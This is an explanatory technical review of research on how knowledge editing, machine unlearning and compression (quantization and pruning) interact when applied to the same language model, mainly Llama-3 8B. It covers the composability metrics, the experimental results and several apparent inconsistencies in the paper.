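# Composable interventions: how editing, unlearning and compression interact in language models

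## What are editing, unlearning and compression, and why would one model need all three?

A large language model predicts text using billions of numbers called weights, which training sets at great expense. Editing, unlearning and compression change the model afterwards. Knowledge editing changes its answers to chosen factual questions and leaves other answers alone. Machine unlearning changes it so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge, such as how to build a biological weapon. Compression reduces the memory or computation it needs, here either by quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits, say 4 instead of 16) or by pruning (setting a share of the weights to zero). In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) call all three "interventions", meaning changes to a targeted property of a model made after pretraining. They study what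 happens when a developer applies several of them to the same model.

In an example close to one in the paper, a model trained before 2020 names swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. An engineer edits the model so that it answers COVID, checks the answer and ships it. Months later the company wants the model on phones. Its eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, too much for most phones, so a second engineer quantizes them to 4 bits, which shrinks the model to about 4 gigabytes. After this change, the model may no longer answer COVID.

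The usual tests of editing and compression don't show whether edits survive compression. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserted 10,000 facts into a 6-billion-parameter model, which then gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and 89.7% of their rephrasings. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-2 70B, and its average over seven general tasks fell from 67.08% to 67.03%. Neither study combined editing with compression, and losing a few dozen corrections would barely change an average like the second study's. So both engineers can get excellent test results even though the model has gone back to answering swine flu.

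The reasons for changing a model arise at different times: facts go out of date, a safety team finds hazardous knowledge, the hardware budget shrinks. Retraining would address them, but it is expensive. Kolbeinsson and colleagues put the training of a 65-billion-parameter Llama model at 21 days on 2,048 GPUs and more than $2.4 million. A model that stays in service for a year or two could easily need editing, unlearning and compression, in an order that nobody planned. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call interventions composable when they don't interfere with one another, and they provide two metrics and a shared codebase for testing this.

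### Three ways to edit a fact

The three editors in this project alter the model's own computation, while some others keep corrections outside the weights, in a separate memory or in the prompt. Llama-3 8B, the main model in the experiments, is a small open model with 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately.

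Fine-tuning is the simplest editing method. It continues ordinary training on the corrected answers, adjusting the weights to make each one more likely. Kolbeinsson and colleagues run 25 small training steps, concentrated on layers 4 to 8.

LoRA, introduced in 2021, freezes the original matrices and trains an addition to each one. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, so it can only express a low-rank change. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two rank-8 factors hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Kolbeinsson and colleagues use a variant called AdaLoRA at rank 8, attach it to the query and value projections of the attention blocks, and train for 70 steps.

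MEMIT, the method of Meng and colleagues, calculates its weight change directly. It treats the output matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. A vector $k$, the key, encodes a subject such as "Michael Jordan". Multiplying it by the matrix $W_0$ returns a vector $m$, the value, which carries what the model has stored about that subject. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining left $W_0$ as the least-squares fit to all the old pairs, the matrix that minimizes $\sum_i \lVert W k_i - m_i \rVert^2$. They add the new pairs to the same sum and look for the matrix that fits old and new together. Subtracting the old condition from the new one leaves an equation for the change alone:

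$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to edit, and the columns of $M_1$ are the values those keys should return. $R$ is therefore the gap between what the layer should return and what it returns now. $C_0$ represents the old keys. Nobody has a list of them, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C_0$ as $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$ from a sample of inputs to the layer, where $\lambda$ (typically 15,000) sets how much weight old associations get relative to new ones. The inverse protects the old associations by shrinking the change along directions that ordinary keys use a lot, while leaving it mostly intact along directions they seldom use.

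MEMIT uses gradient descent to find the new values. For each fact, it searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer when placed at the last token of the subject in the last edited layer. It then spreads the required shift over several layers in roughly equal portions. With layers 4 to 8, as in the main experiments, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the shift, layer 5 a quarter of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest.

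### Three ways to unlearn a subject

Retraining a model without the offending text removes the knowledge cleanly, but costs too much for large models. The three methods here approximate the result.

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign of each update reversed, so training on text about the unwanted subject makes the correct next token less likely. The method does nothing to protect the rest of the model. Kolbeinsson and colleagues applied it to the last 16 layers of Llama-3 8B, using only 50 training samples. Accuracy on WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, fell from 58% to 46%, still far above the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a general exam benchmark, fell just as far, from 62% to 50%, and the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text rose to infinity.

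Gradient difference, from early 2024, adds a second term that keeps the correct tokens likely on unrelated text, here Wikipedia articles. The balance between the terms matters a lot, because the model can lower the first so easily that it swamps the second. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that weighting the second term heavily solved this. They report the weight as 400 in the text but 40 in the table of settings; 40 seems more likely, since the highest value they list trying is 100. WMDP accuracy fell to 26%, close to guessing, but MMLU still dropped to 52%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 5.54 in the untouched model to 4.48, which suggests that the second term protected performance on text similar to its training sample more than it protected general knowledge.

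RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activations and leaves its output probabilities out of the loss. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the WMDP questions. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\lVert h(x_F) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\lVert h(x_R) - h_0(x_R) \rVert_2^2$$

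Here $h(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer when the model reads text $x$, and $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model. The first part pushes the activations for hazardous text $x_F$ towards $c\,u$, where $c$ is a constant and $u$ is a random direction that is drawn once and then fixed. The second part, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the activations for harmless text $x_R$ close to their original values. Li and colleagues took their hazardous text from biology papers and GitHub documents. An earlier version of the method, called CUT, used the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at", each followed by the same subject, instead of a random direction.

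Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that RMU's random push leaves later layers with something close to noise, so the model loses confidence in every candidate token and produces wrong or meaningless answers. They also found that RMU is less effective in middle and late layers, where activations can be larger than the constant $c$. That fits Kolbeinsson and colleagues' choice of layer 3, after a search that went as deep as layer 17. They report that most settings either left the model unchanged or badly harmed it. The setting they chose brought WMDP accuracy to 29% and left MMLU at 57%, the mildest general damage of the three methods.

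### Four ways to compress, and what each one preserves

All four compression methods use a small sample of ordinary text, called the calibration data. Three of them have much the same aim, to keep each layer's output on that text close to the original. If $X$ holds the inputs to a layer with weights $W$, the compressed weights $\widehat{W}$ should make $\lVert WX - \widehat{W}X \rVert^2$ small.

SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, introduced, prunes with this objective in view and repairs as it goes. The error from deleting weight $w_m$ is

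$$\varepsilon_m = \frac{w_m^2}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad H = XX^{\top}$$

Deleting a weight does little harm if the weight is small, or if other inputs carry much the same information and their weights can be adjusted to compensate. SparseGPT goes through the matrix column by column, deletes such weights, and adjusts those in later columns to make up for the loss.

Wanda, the pruning method of Sun and colleagues, omits the repair step. It scores each weight as $|W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$, its size times the typical strength of the input it multiplies, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights in each row. Input strength matters because a few inputs in large language models are about 100 times stronger than the rest. A weight of 0.1 on an input of strength 100 contributes more than a weight of 1 on an input of strength 1, but pruning by size alone would delete the smaller weight first.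 Sun and colleagues show that SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of theirs if one ignores correlations between inputs. Both methods hurt small models more than large ones. With half its weights removed by either method, LLaMA-2 7B fell from 59.71% to 56.24% on the seven tasks.

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights to 3 or 4 bits, column by column in a fixed order. After each column, it adjusts the columns not yet rounded to offset the error, much as SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights after deleting some. *AWQ* (2023) is based on the observation that a small fraction of the weights accounts for most of the harm from rounding. It finds these weights by looking for large activations, then rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

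None of these methods takes a list of edited facts or forbidden subjects as an input. Sun and colleagues calibrated both pruning methods on 128 passages of web text. If none of the passages mentions the subject of an edit, damage to that edit adds almost nothing to the error that the method minimizes. MEMIT edits face a more specific risk. MEMIT's $C_0$ and the $XX^{\top}$ in the compression objective both record which directions ordinary inputs use. MEMIT makes its changes in directions that ordinary inputs rarely use, where compression errors add least to the objective. Rounding can also undo an edit, because 4 bits allow only 16 levels and a small correction to a weight may round back to the old level.

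This argument rests on the formulas, and only running the combinations can show how much of an edit a real compressor destroys. The compressor reproduces the outputs of $W$, which already includes the edited weights, and mild compression leaves little error in any direction.

### The project and its versions

Researchers had tried some combinations before. Frantar and Alistarh pruned half the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model and quantized the rest to 4 bits, with almost no rise in perplexity. But both steps are kinds of compression, and perplexity measures general text prediction. *Composing Knowledge and Compression Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, was the first to combine different categories. It combined editing with compression but not unlearning, and reported that compression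 undoes edits faster than it reduces general performance.

A larger team added unlearning. Kolbeinsson and colleagues posted the first preprint of *Composable Interventions* on 9 July 2024, with 310 compositions, all on Llama-3 8B. The version that Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) published at ICLR has 417. It repeats selected combinations on Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat, two open models of similar size, and adds smaller checks on an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. It tests only one or two methods per category on these extra models, and the team found no workable RMU settings for Yi.

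The models are old by the standards of late 2026, but several of the methods still appear in current research. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) proposes a rival to RMU and calls RMU one of the most widely used unlearning methods, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) discusses it alongside gradient ascent. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses MEMIT to represent editors that locate a fact before changing it, and *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes MEMIT's update in detail. In compression, *G²PTQ* (2026) compares its method with GPTQ, *SpenseGPT* (2026) describes SparseGPT's procedure while presenting a new pruning scheme, and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a report on shrinking a Polish language model, covers Wanda as background. These are research papers, so they are better evidence of what researchers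 build on and compare against than of what companies use on deployed models.

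## How is composability measured, and what does the released code provide?

Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe editing, unlearning and compression in the same terms, so that one test can cover any pair of them. In their framework an intervention, written $\phi$, has four parts:

- an operator $\omega(f_\theta, \gamma)$, the procedure that turns a model $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ into a changed model
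- settings $\gamma$, which typically control how strong the change is
- a loss $\ell$, the quantity that the procedure tries to make small
- a criterion $\kappa$, a test score from 0 to 1 on which higher is better

For Wanda, the main setting is the sparsity and the criterion is accuracy on MMLU. For MEMIT, the main criterion is how well the model gives the new answers. A composition applies one intervention to the output of another, so $\phi_j \circ \phi_i(f)$ means $i$ first, then $j$. To see what pruning does to an edit, one edits the model, prunes it and scores the edits, then starts again from the original model and prunes before editing and scoring.

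### The scores

Edit success compares the tokens in the model's response with the tokens in the target answer. If $G$ is the set of tokens in the response, $T$ the set in the target and $C$ the set they share, the score for one question is

$$F_1 = \frac{2|C|}{|G| + |T|}$$

This is the harmonic mean of precision, $|C|/|G|$, and recall, $|C|/|T|$. If the right answer is "New York City" and each word is a token, the response "New York" gets 0.8 and "The answer is New York City" gets 0.67. An average edit success of 0.70 could come from 35 perfect answers and 15 that score 0, or from 50 partly right ones, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the model got 70% of the facts right.

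Edit generalization is the same score on ten rephrasings of each edited question. Strict edit locality is the same score on randomly chosen questions outside the edited set, and is meant to detect side effects.

WMDP accuracy is an average over the biology and cybersecurity parts of the question set, which together have 3,260 questions. Guessing yields 25%, as on MMLU. Unlearning aims for low WMDP accuracy, but the framework treats higher values as better, so the criterion has to be 1 minus the accuracy.

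Low WMDP accuracy can also come from general damage to the model. Without any unlearning, Wanda at 75% sparsity lowers WMDP accuracy from 58% to 26%, but it also lowers MMLU from 62% to 23%, so the two scores have to be read together. Kolbeinsson and colleagues caution that WMDP is an imperfect test of unlearning in general, but they use it because they think it is good enough for studying composition.

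### Order-free error and order sensitivity

Let $a(\gamma)$ be the score when intervention $i$ comes first, and $b(\gamma)$ the score when $j$ comes first. In the experiments $\gamma$ is usually the compression level. The two metrics are

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \int \max\big(a(\gamma),\, b(\gamma)\big)\, d\gamma$$

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \int \big|a(\gamma) - b(\gamma)\big|\, d\gamma$$

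Both metrics are areas on a graph of score against compression level, with one curve for each order of applying the interventions. Order-free error is the area above the higher curve, and order sensitivity is the area between the curves. Lower is better for both. The areas only stay between 0 and 1 if the range of compression levels is scaled to length 1, which makes each area an average over that range.

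For example, editing by fine-tuning was combined with Wanda pruning and scored on edit success at six sparsity levels from 25% to 75%. With editing first, the scores are 0.96, 0.88, 0.65, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.02. With pruning first, they are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.05. A plain average over the six levels gives an order-free error of 0.29 and an order sensitivity of about 0.23.

At some of those levels, the model is useless in practice. At 65% sparsity, for example, Llama-3 8B does no better than guessing on MMLU. Kolbeinsson and colleagues therefore allow a cut-off that limits the sweep to levels at which the model still works acceptably. Stopping at 45% lowers the order-free error to 0.03 and the order sensitivity to 0.14. The results depend heavily on the range, which the paper doesn't fix. It plots the curves, but its tables report the two metrics at only one level for each kind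 of compression, 25% sparsity for pruning and 4 bits for quantization.

At a single setting the integrals disappear. Order-free error becomes $1 - \max(a, b)$ and order sensitivity becomes $|a - b|$. Here are the results for MEMIT and Wanda at 25% sparsity, with the scores of the untouched model and of MEMIT alone for comparison:

| Measure | Untouched | MEMIT alone | MEMIT, then Wanda | Wanda, then MEMIT | Order-free error | Order sensitivity |
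|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Generalization | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Strict locality | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| MMLU | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

The order sensitivity for edit success is 0.24, the difference between scores of 94.59% and 70.11%. Rounding the scores to whole percentages first would give 0.25. The standard error of the order sensitivity over ten batches of edits is 0.03. At the next sparsity level, the order sensitivity is much smaller.

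The paper's equation for the first metric has "min" where the formula above has "max". This apparent misprint goes back to the July 2024 preprint by Kolbeinsson and colleagues. The sentence introducing the equation describes the area above the maximum of the two curves, and the published tables match that description. Implementing the metric with "min" would change the order-free error for edit success in the table above from 0.05 to 0.30. The metric would also depend on order, because it would give the error of the worse order, which always equals the order-free error computed with "max" plus the order sensitivity.

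Order-free error and order sensitivity are both needed, since either can be perfect when the other is terrible. Edit success is 0 when LoRA editing comes before gradient ascent and 1 when it comes after, so the order-free error is 0 and the order sensitivity is 1. A pair that destroys every edit in both orders would have an order-free error of 1 and an order sensitivity of 0. Order sensitivity also has no sign, so readers need the underlying scores to learn which order was better.

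### Reading the numbers

Order-free error includes the error the model had before any intervention. The unmodified model scores 62% on MMLU, an error of 0.38, so the interventions added only 0.03 of the 0.41 in the table. On WMDP, the lowest meaningful value is about 0.25, the accuracy of random guessing. An order-free error of 0.27 is therefore close to ideal for WMDP but would be poor for edit success.

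Comparing with the single intervention is more informative. MEMIT alone reaches an edit success of 0.89, and the score is 0.19 lower when the model is pruned afterwards and 0.06 higher when it is pruned beforehand. Kolbeinsson and colleagues describe this comparison as the first step of their evaluation, but neither metric includes it.

Strict locality has a worse problem. It can favor an editor that changes unrelated answers over one that leaves them alone. The untouched model scores 0.04, so damage to unrelated answers can lower the score by at most 0.04. Fine-tuning alone raises it to 0.11, and fine-tuning after 4-bit AWQ raises it to 0.15, perhaps because the model picks up the short answer style of the edited questions. An editor that left every unrelated answer alone would stay at 0.04 and get an order-free error of 0.96, while fine-tuning, which evidently changes some of those answers,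 gets 0.85.

The two metrics are also computed separately for each measure. The better order may differ between measures, so the table of metrics can list figures from two different models for the same pair of interventions. For gradient difference with 4-bit GPTQ, the table gives an order-free error of 0.24 on WMDP and 0.44 on MMLU. The WMDP figure comes from unlearning and then quantizing, which leaves MMLU accuracy at only 32%. The MMLU figure comes from quantizing and then unlearning, which gives 56% accuracy on MMLU and 27% on WMDP.

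Kolbeinsson and colleagues rank methods by "wins", the number of comparisons in which a method beats its rivals, with ties counting as losses. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 0.40. By this count, SparseGPT composes better with editing than Wanda, the other pruning method, by 8 wins to 6. But four of SparseGPT's wins are on strict locality and MMLU, each by 0.01 in the published figures. Wanda leads by 6 to 4 on edit success and generalization alone. Among the editors, MEMIT has 14 wins, fine-tuning 9 and LoRA 4. MEMIT and fine-tuning each get four of their wins from strict locality, where scores can hardly drop. I would not put much weight on either ranking.

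### The experiments

The main experiments use Llama-3 8B, with editing questions from zsRE, a 2017 question-answering dataset. Each result is an average over ten batches of 50 randomly selected edits. The team treats compression as deterministic and reports that repeated unlearning runs varied by about half a percentage point. They ran MMLU with a standard open-source test harness, and the full tables also include perplexity on Wikipedia text.

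Both pruning methods run at 25%, 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% sparsity. Both quantization methods run at 2, 3, 4 and 8 bits, and the full tables also include AWQ at 5 and 6 bits. The tables list the average number of bits per weight, which differs widely between the two headline levels. A model at 25% sparsity averages 12.25 bits per weight, 23% less than the original 16, while a 4-bit model averages 4.25, 73% less. (The pruning figures are consistent with counting 16 bits for each remaining weight and 1 for each deleted one.) So if a pruned model keeps its edits better than a quantized one at these levels, that is little evidence about which technique preserves edits better. Kolbeinsson and colleagues say they generally avoid comparing the two because people use them for different reasons.

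The abstract of the first version by Kolbeinsson and colleagues reports 310 compositions, but that total seems to include 28 models with only a single intervention. The tables in that version have 282 ordered pairs, counting each compression level separately: 132 of editing with compression, 132 of unlearning with compression, and 18 of editing with unlearning. Adding the 28 single-intervention models gives exactly 310.

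### Compressing twice

With most methods, an engineer who compresses a model before editing it has to compress it again afterward to keep it small. A quantized model stores each weight as a small integer, together with scaling factors that many weights share. Editing methods make fine adjustments to ordinary 16-bit numbers, so the engineer has to unpack the model first. Unpacking returns the model to its full size without restoring the precision lost to rounding. Pruning leads to a similar problem, since MEMIT's update can put nonzero values where the pruning method had left zeros.

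Kolbeinsson and colleagues write that most compression techniques require decompression, so they recompress with the same technique after editing or unlearning. In their preprint, they make the narrower claim that some compressed models require decompression, and they describe recompression in those cases. Neither version lists the cases that require decompression.

The relevant comparison is then between edit–compress and compress–edit–compress. Both compress the model after the edit, but in the first the editor starts from an intact model, and in the second from one that compression has already changed. With pruning, the extra pass could plausibly help because the editor fits the new answers to a model that already lacks the pruned weights. The second pass can then remove many of the same weights again, since they are still at or near zero. With quantization, the second rounding could just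 as easily erase a small correction.

This also changes what the advice to compress first means in practice. An engineer who has only the 4-gigabyte version of Llama-3 8B needs a machine that can hold the 16-gigabyte version to edit the model, and has to run the compressor again.

One set of results makes me doubt that every method got the second compression pass. Fine-tuning followed by 3-bit AWQ leaves an edit success of 0.70. With AWQ first, edit success is 1.00, about the same as fine-tuning without compression (0.99). Three bits allow only eight levels, so rounding the weights a second time should lower edit success at least a little. The result would be easier to explain if the team had scored these models before recompressing them. However, the table lists 3.25 bits per weight for both orders, as expected after recompression, and the paper doesn't discuss this. If the second pass was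 missing, AWQ's "compress first" results would describe a model that is no longer small.

### The code

The code is public on GitHub at hartvigsen-group/composable-interventions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues present it as a single codebase that brings together existing implementations of popular interventions and the two composability metrics. They argue that the lack of such shared code had held back tests across categories of intervention. That seems right, because editing, unlearning and compression methods come from separate research projects, and someone who wants to prune an edited model would otherwise have to make those projects' code work together.

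The paper describes the codebase as extendable and invites others to try more models and architectures, but gives no instructions for adding a method. Judging by the framework, a new method would need a procedure that takes a model and returns a changed one, a set of strengths to try, and a test score. The paper makes no commitment to maintain the code and names no licence for it, so anyone who wants to build a product on it should confirm the licence terms first.

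Several details of the experiments would be worth checking in the code before trying to reproduce them:

- Whether the retention weight in gradient difference was 400 or 40, since both versions of the paper have the mismatch.
- The learning rate for gradient ascent and gradient difference. The selected value, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, is not among the four that the paper lists as searched, though an ellipsis in the list leaves room for it.
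- The exact calculation of edit success. The main text describes a score based on the model's most likely tokens, and the appendix describes one based on a generated response. These can differ when a model gives the right answer inside a longer sentence.
- The constant $c$ in RMU, which sets how far the method pushes activations. The paper gives three RMU settings and otherwise relies on the defaults in the original RMU code.
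- The calibration text for the four compressors, which the paper doesn't name and which could affect how well edits survive.
- Which models went through recompression, and whether the scoring came before or after it.

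## Does an edited fact survive compression?

Mild compression leaves nearly all edits in place, and harsh compression removes most of them. In between, the result depends on the editor, the compressor and which runs first. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tried three editors with four compressors on Llama-3 8B. In the table below, the score before each slash is for editing first, and the score after it is for compressing first. The first three score columns show edit success, and the last shows MMLU accuracy for the fine-tuned models.

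| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA | MMLU (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 / 0.44 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.58 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.58 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 0.27 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.12 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.46 / 0.42 |
| AWQ, 8 bits | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.60 |
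| AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.46 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| SparseGPT, 25% | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| SparseGPT, 45% | 0.64 / 0.96 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 0.54 |
| Wanda, 25% | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| Wanda, 45% | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 0.37 / 0.74 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

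At 8 bits, neither quantizer visibly harms the edits. *LadderEdit* (2026), which presents a way to store thousands of edits compactly, reports a similar result for the same model and question set. Quantizing the stored LoRA edits to 8 bits lowered their average score from 0.94 to 0.93 after 2,000 edits. However, that test quantized only the edits, not the underlying model.

At 4 bits, how well an edit survives depends heavily on the quantizer. Fine-tuned edits fall from 0.99 to 0.79 under GPTQ but only to 0.95 under AWQ. LoRA edits fall from 1.00 to 0.58 under GPTQ and to 0.91 under AWQ. Without edits, the two quantized models are the same size and both score 60% on MMLU, so an engineer comparing them on size and MMLU would have no reason to expect this difference.

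The GPTQ figures may be unreliable. The unedited 4-bit GPTQ model has a perplexity of 9.97 on Wikipedia text, worse than the 3-bit GPTQ model (8.60) and much worse than the 4-bit AWQ model (5.91). A 4-bit model should do better than a 3-bit one, so something may have gone wrong in the 4-bit GPTQ runs. If so, a well-tuned GPTQ might keep more edits than the table shows.

### Why a general benchmark misses the damage

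The clearest case is editing by fine-tuning and pruning with SparseGPT to 45% sparsity. Edit success is 0.64 when the edits are made before pruning and 0.96 when they are made after. MMLU accuracy is nearly the same in the two orders, at 53% and 54%, and so is perplexity, at 7.48 and 7.49. Someone who checked only these two metrics could see from MMLU that pruning lowered accuracy in both models, but not that edit success was a third lower in the first.

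With 4-bit GPTQ, fine-tuning before quantizing preserves more of the edits than quantizing first (0.79 against 0.44), but the resulting model has a higher perplexity (12.93 against 6.40). Choosing the order by perplexity alone would select the model that keeps fewer edits.

*Linger and Lose* (2026) reports a related problem in small models trained from scratch with ternary weights, which can take only three values. The training loss and benchmark scores of these models can stay almost the same while the amount of knowledge they hold falls by more than half. The models lost knowledge during training, not through later compression, so the parallel is only partial. Still, the result suggests that these measures can also fail to detect the loss of knowledge that was never edited.

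### Which should come first?

Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend editing after pruning or AWQ, but before GPTQ. The results for fine-tuning and LoRA mostly support this. At 45% sparsity, pruning before editing, rather than after, raises fine-tuning's edit success by about 0.3 with either SparseGPT or Wanda, and LoRA's by 0.28 with SparseGPT and 0.37 with Wanda. Fine-tuning can reach an edit success of 0.89 even on a model that SparseGPT has pruned to 65% sparsity, although a model pruned that much barely beats guessing on MMLU.

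MEMIT doesn't fit the rule so well. At 45% sparsity, its score with SparseGPT is 0.62 in both orders, and with Wanda it is slightly higher when editing comes first. Pruning can remove an existing edit, but it can also make a model harder to edit. Fine-tuning still works well on a pruned model, so it benefits from coming second, while MEMIT works poorly on one and has little to gain. At 55% sparsity with SparseGPT, MEMIT scores 0.28 when editing comes first and only 0.37 when pruning comes first.

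With GPTQ, it is better to edit before compressing. At 4 bits, fine-tuning after GPTQ scores only 0.44 and LoRA only 0.21, probably because recompression erases small corrections. Both methods still score 1.00 when applied after 3-bit AWQ, so it is unclear whether the AWQ models were recompressed, which also casts doubt on the advice to run AWQ first.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's lead authors, gave a simpler rule in a 2024 talk hosted by the software company Arize. He said that anyone who prunes more than a quarter of the weights or quantizes below 8 bits should edit afterward. For a fine-tuned model and 4-bit GPTQ, following that rule would lower edit success by 0.35.

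### The 0.24 gap between MEMIT and Wanda

The paper's main example of order sensitivity is the 0.24 gap in edit success between the two orders of applying MEMIT and Wanda at 25% sparsity. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude from the gap's small standard error that such differences are real.

The neighboring results make it hard to accept this gap as a general property of the pair. At 35% sparsity the two orders score 0.85 and 0.86, and at 45% the gap is 0.03 in the other direction. With MEMIT first, edit success rises from 0.70 to 0.85 as Wanda removes more weights, which makes little sense if pruning destroys the edits. Pruning to 25% with SparseGPT instead leaves edit success at 0.87. When RMU unlearning follows MEMIT and Wanda, edit success is 99.5%, although unlearning has no obvious way to restore a lost edit.

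MEMIT's scores also vary when the model has barely changed. Quantizing Llama-3 8B to 8 bits leaves its MMLU accuracy, WMDP accuracy and perplexity the same to two decimal places. Yet MEMIT scores 0.89 alone, 0.94 when either 8-bit quantizer follows it, 0.95 after 8-bit GPTQ and 0.98 after 8-bit AWQ. These are nearly five runs of the same experiment, and they differ by up to 0.09, so differences of that size between orders are weak evidence that order matters for MEMIT.

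The standard error of 0.03 measures how much the result varies between batches of questions. It is small, so the low score probably has a cause common to all ten batches. If two batches had failed completely, the average could have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.7, but the standard error would have been nearer 0.12. The common cause could be a real effect confined to this sparsity level or a fault in the run, such as a wrong setting that affected every batch. The standard error could be small in either case, so the obvious way to find out which is to repeat the run.

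Fine-tuning with SparseGPT is a better example of order sensitivity, because the gap grows steadily with compression, from 0.03 at 25% sparsity to 0.14 at 35%, 0.32 at 45% and 0.62 at 55%.

### Do other models behave the same way?

The MEMIT–Wanda gap is 0.00 on Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B Chat. With 4-bit AWQ instead of Wanda, the gap is 0.11 on Mistral and 0.01 on Llama and Yi. Kolbeinsson and colleagues acknowledge that editing with compression is the exception to their finding that order sensitivity is similar across models.

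On the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, MEMIT scores 93.9% when applied before Wanda and 99.1% when applied after it. The paper presents this as confirmation that compressing first is significantly better. Compressing first does score higher again, but by 5 points rather than the earlier 24, and by only 0.3 points on rephrased questions.

The check on a 1-billion-parameter Llama tests fine-tuning and LoRA with Wanda pruning, but leaves out MEMIT. Pruning before editing again gives higher edit success, with 100% against 90% for fine-tuning and 100% against 98% for LoRA. But fine-tuning does worse on rephrased questions when pruning comes first, 65% against 75%. The better order for fine-tuning therefore depends on whether the edit needs to work when users phrase questions their own way or only on the original questions.

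None of these checks includes GPTQ, so the advice to edit before GPTQ is based on results from one model. The checks on Mistral and Yi also stop at 25% sparsity and 4 bits, so they don't cover the pruning levels where the order of editing and pruning has its largest and most consistent effects on Llama-3 8B.

### Why would edits be so fragile?

In the same talk, O'Brien suggested that edits may not change a model's knowledge very deeply. Other researchers had found that edits often fail when someone rephrases the question or asks about a logical consequence of the edited fact. Pruning changes a model's internals drastically even when its overall performance holds up, so it might undo such shallow changes. O'Brien called this idea "very half baked" and said the team had measured outcomes without investigating their causes.

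The results partly fit the idea. Before compression, MEMIT's edits carry over best to rephrased questions (0.85), followed by fine-tuning's (0.82) and LoRA's (0.71). The three editors rank the same way on edit success after 4-bit GPTQ and after 3-bit AWQ. After 3-bit AWQ, for example, edit success is 0.83 for MEMIT, 0.70 for fine-tuning and 0.46 for LoRA. However, three editors are too few to show that depth is the reason, and they also differ in which weights they change and by how much.

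Fine-tuning, like compression, can remove edits. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports experiments in which edited models were trained further on unrelated commonsense questions. The worst decay occurred in a Llama 2 model with 1,000 edits from AlphaEdit, an editor that confines its changes to directions nearly orthogonal to existing knowledge. LoRA training cut its edit success from 93.23% to 50.45%. MEMIT's edits generally held up better than AlphaEdit's, and in one case further training raised their success by 3.37 points. An unrelated change to the weights can evidently help an edit as well as harm it, which is hard to explain if edits simply wear away.

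A separate question is whether compression erases knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, call these possibilities "forgotten" and "displaced". They compressed two models of about 7 billion parameters, using 3-bit GPTQ or pruning with SparseGPT to 50% sparsity. They then tried to restore performance with LoRA training, which changes the model's weights, and with prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and trains a short sequence of vectors placed before each input. They reasoned that the model would need new weights to relearn lost knowledge, whereas a prompt might be enough to redirect it to knowledge it still had.

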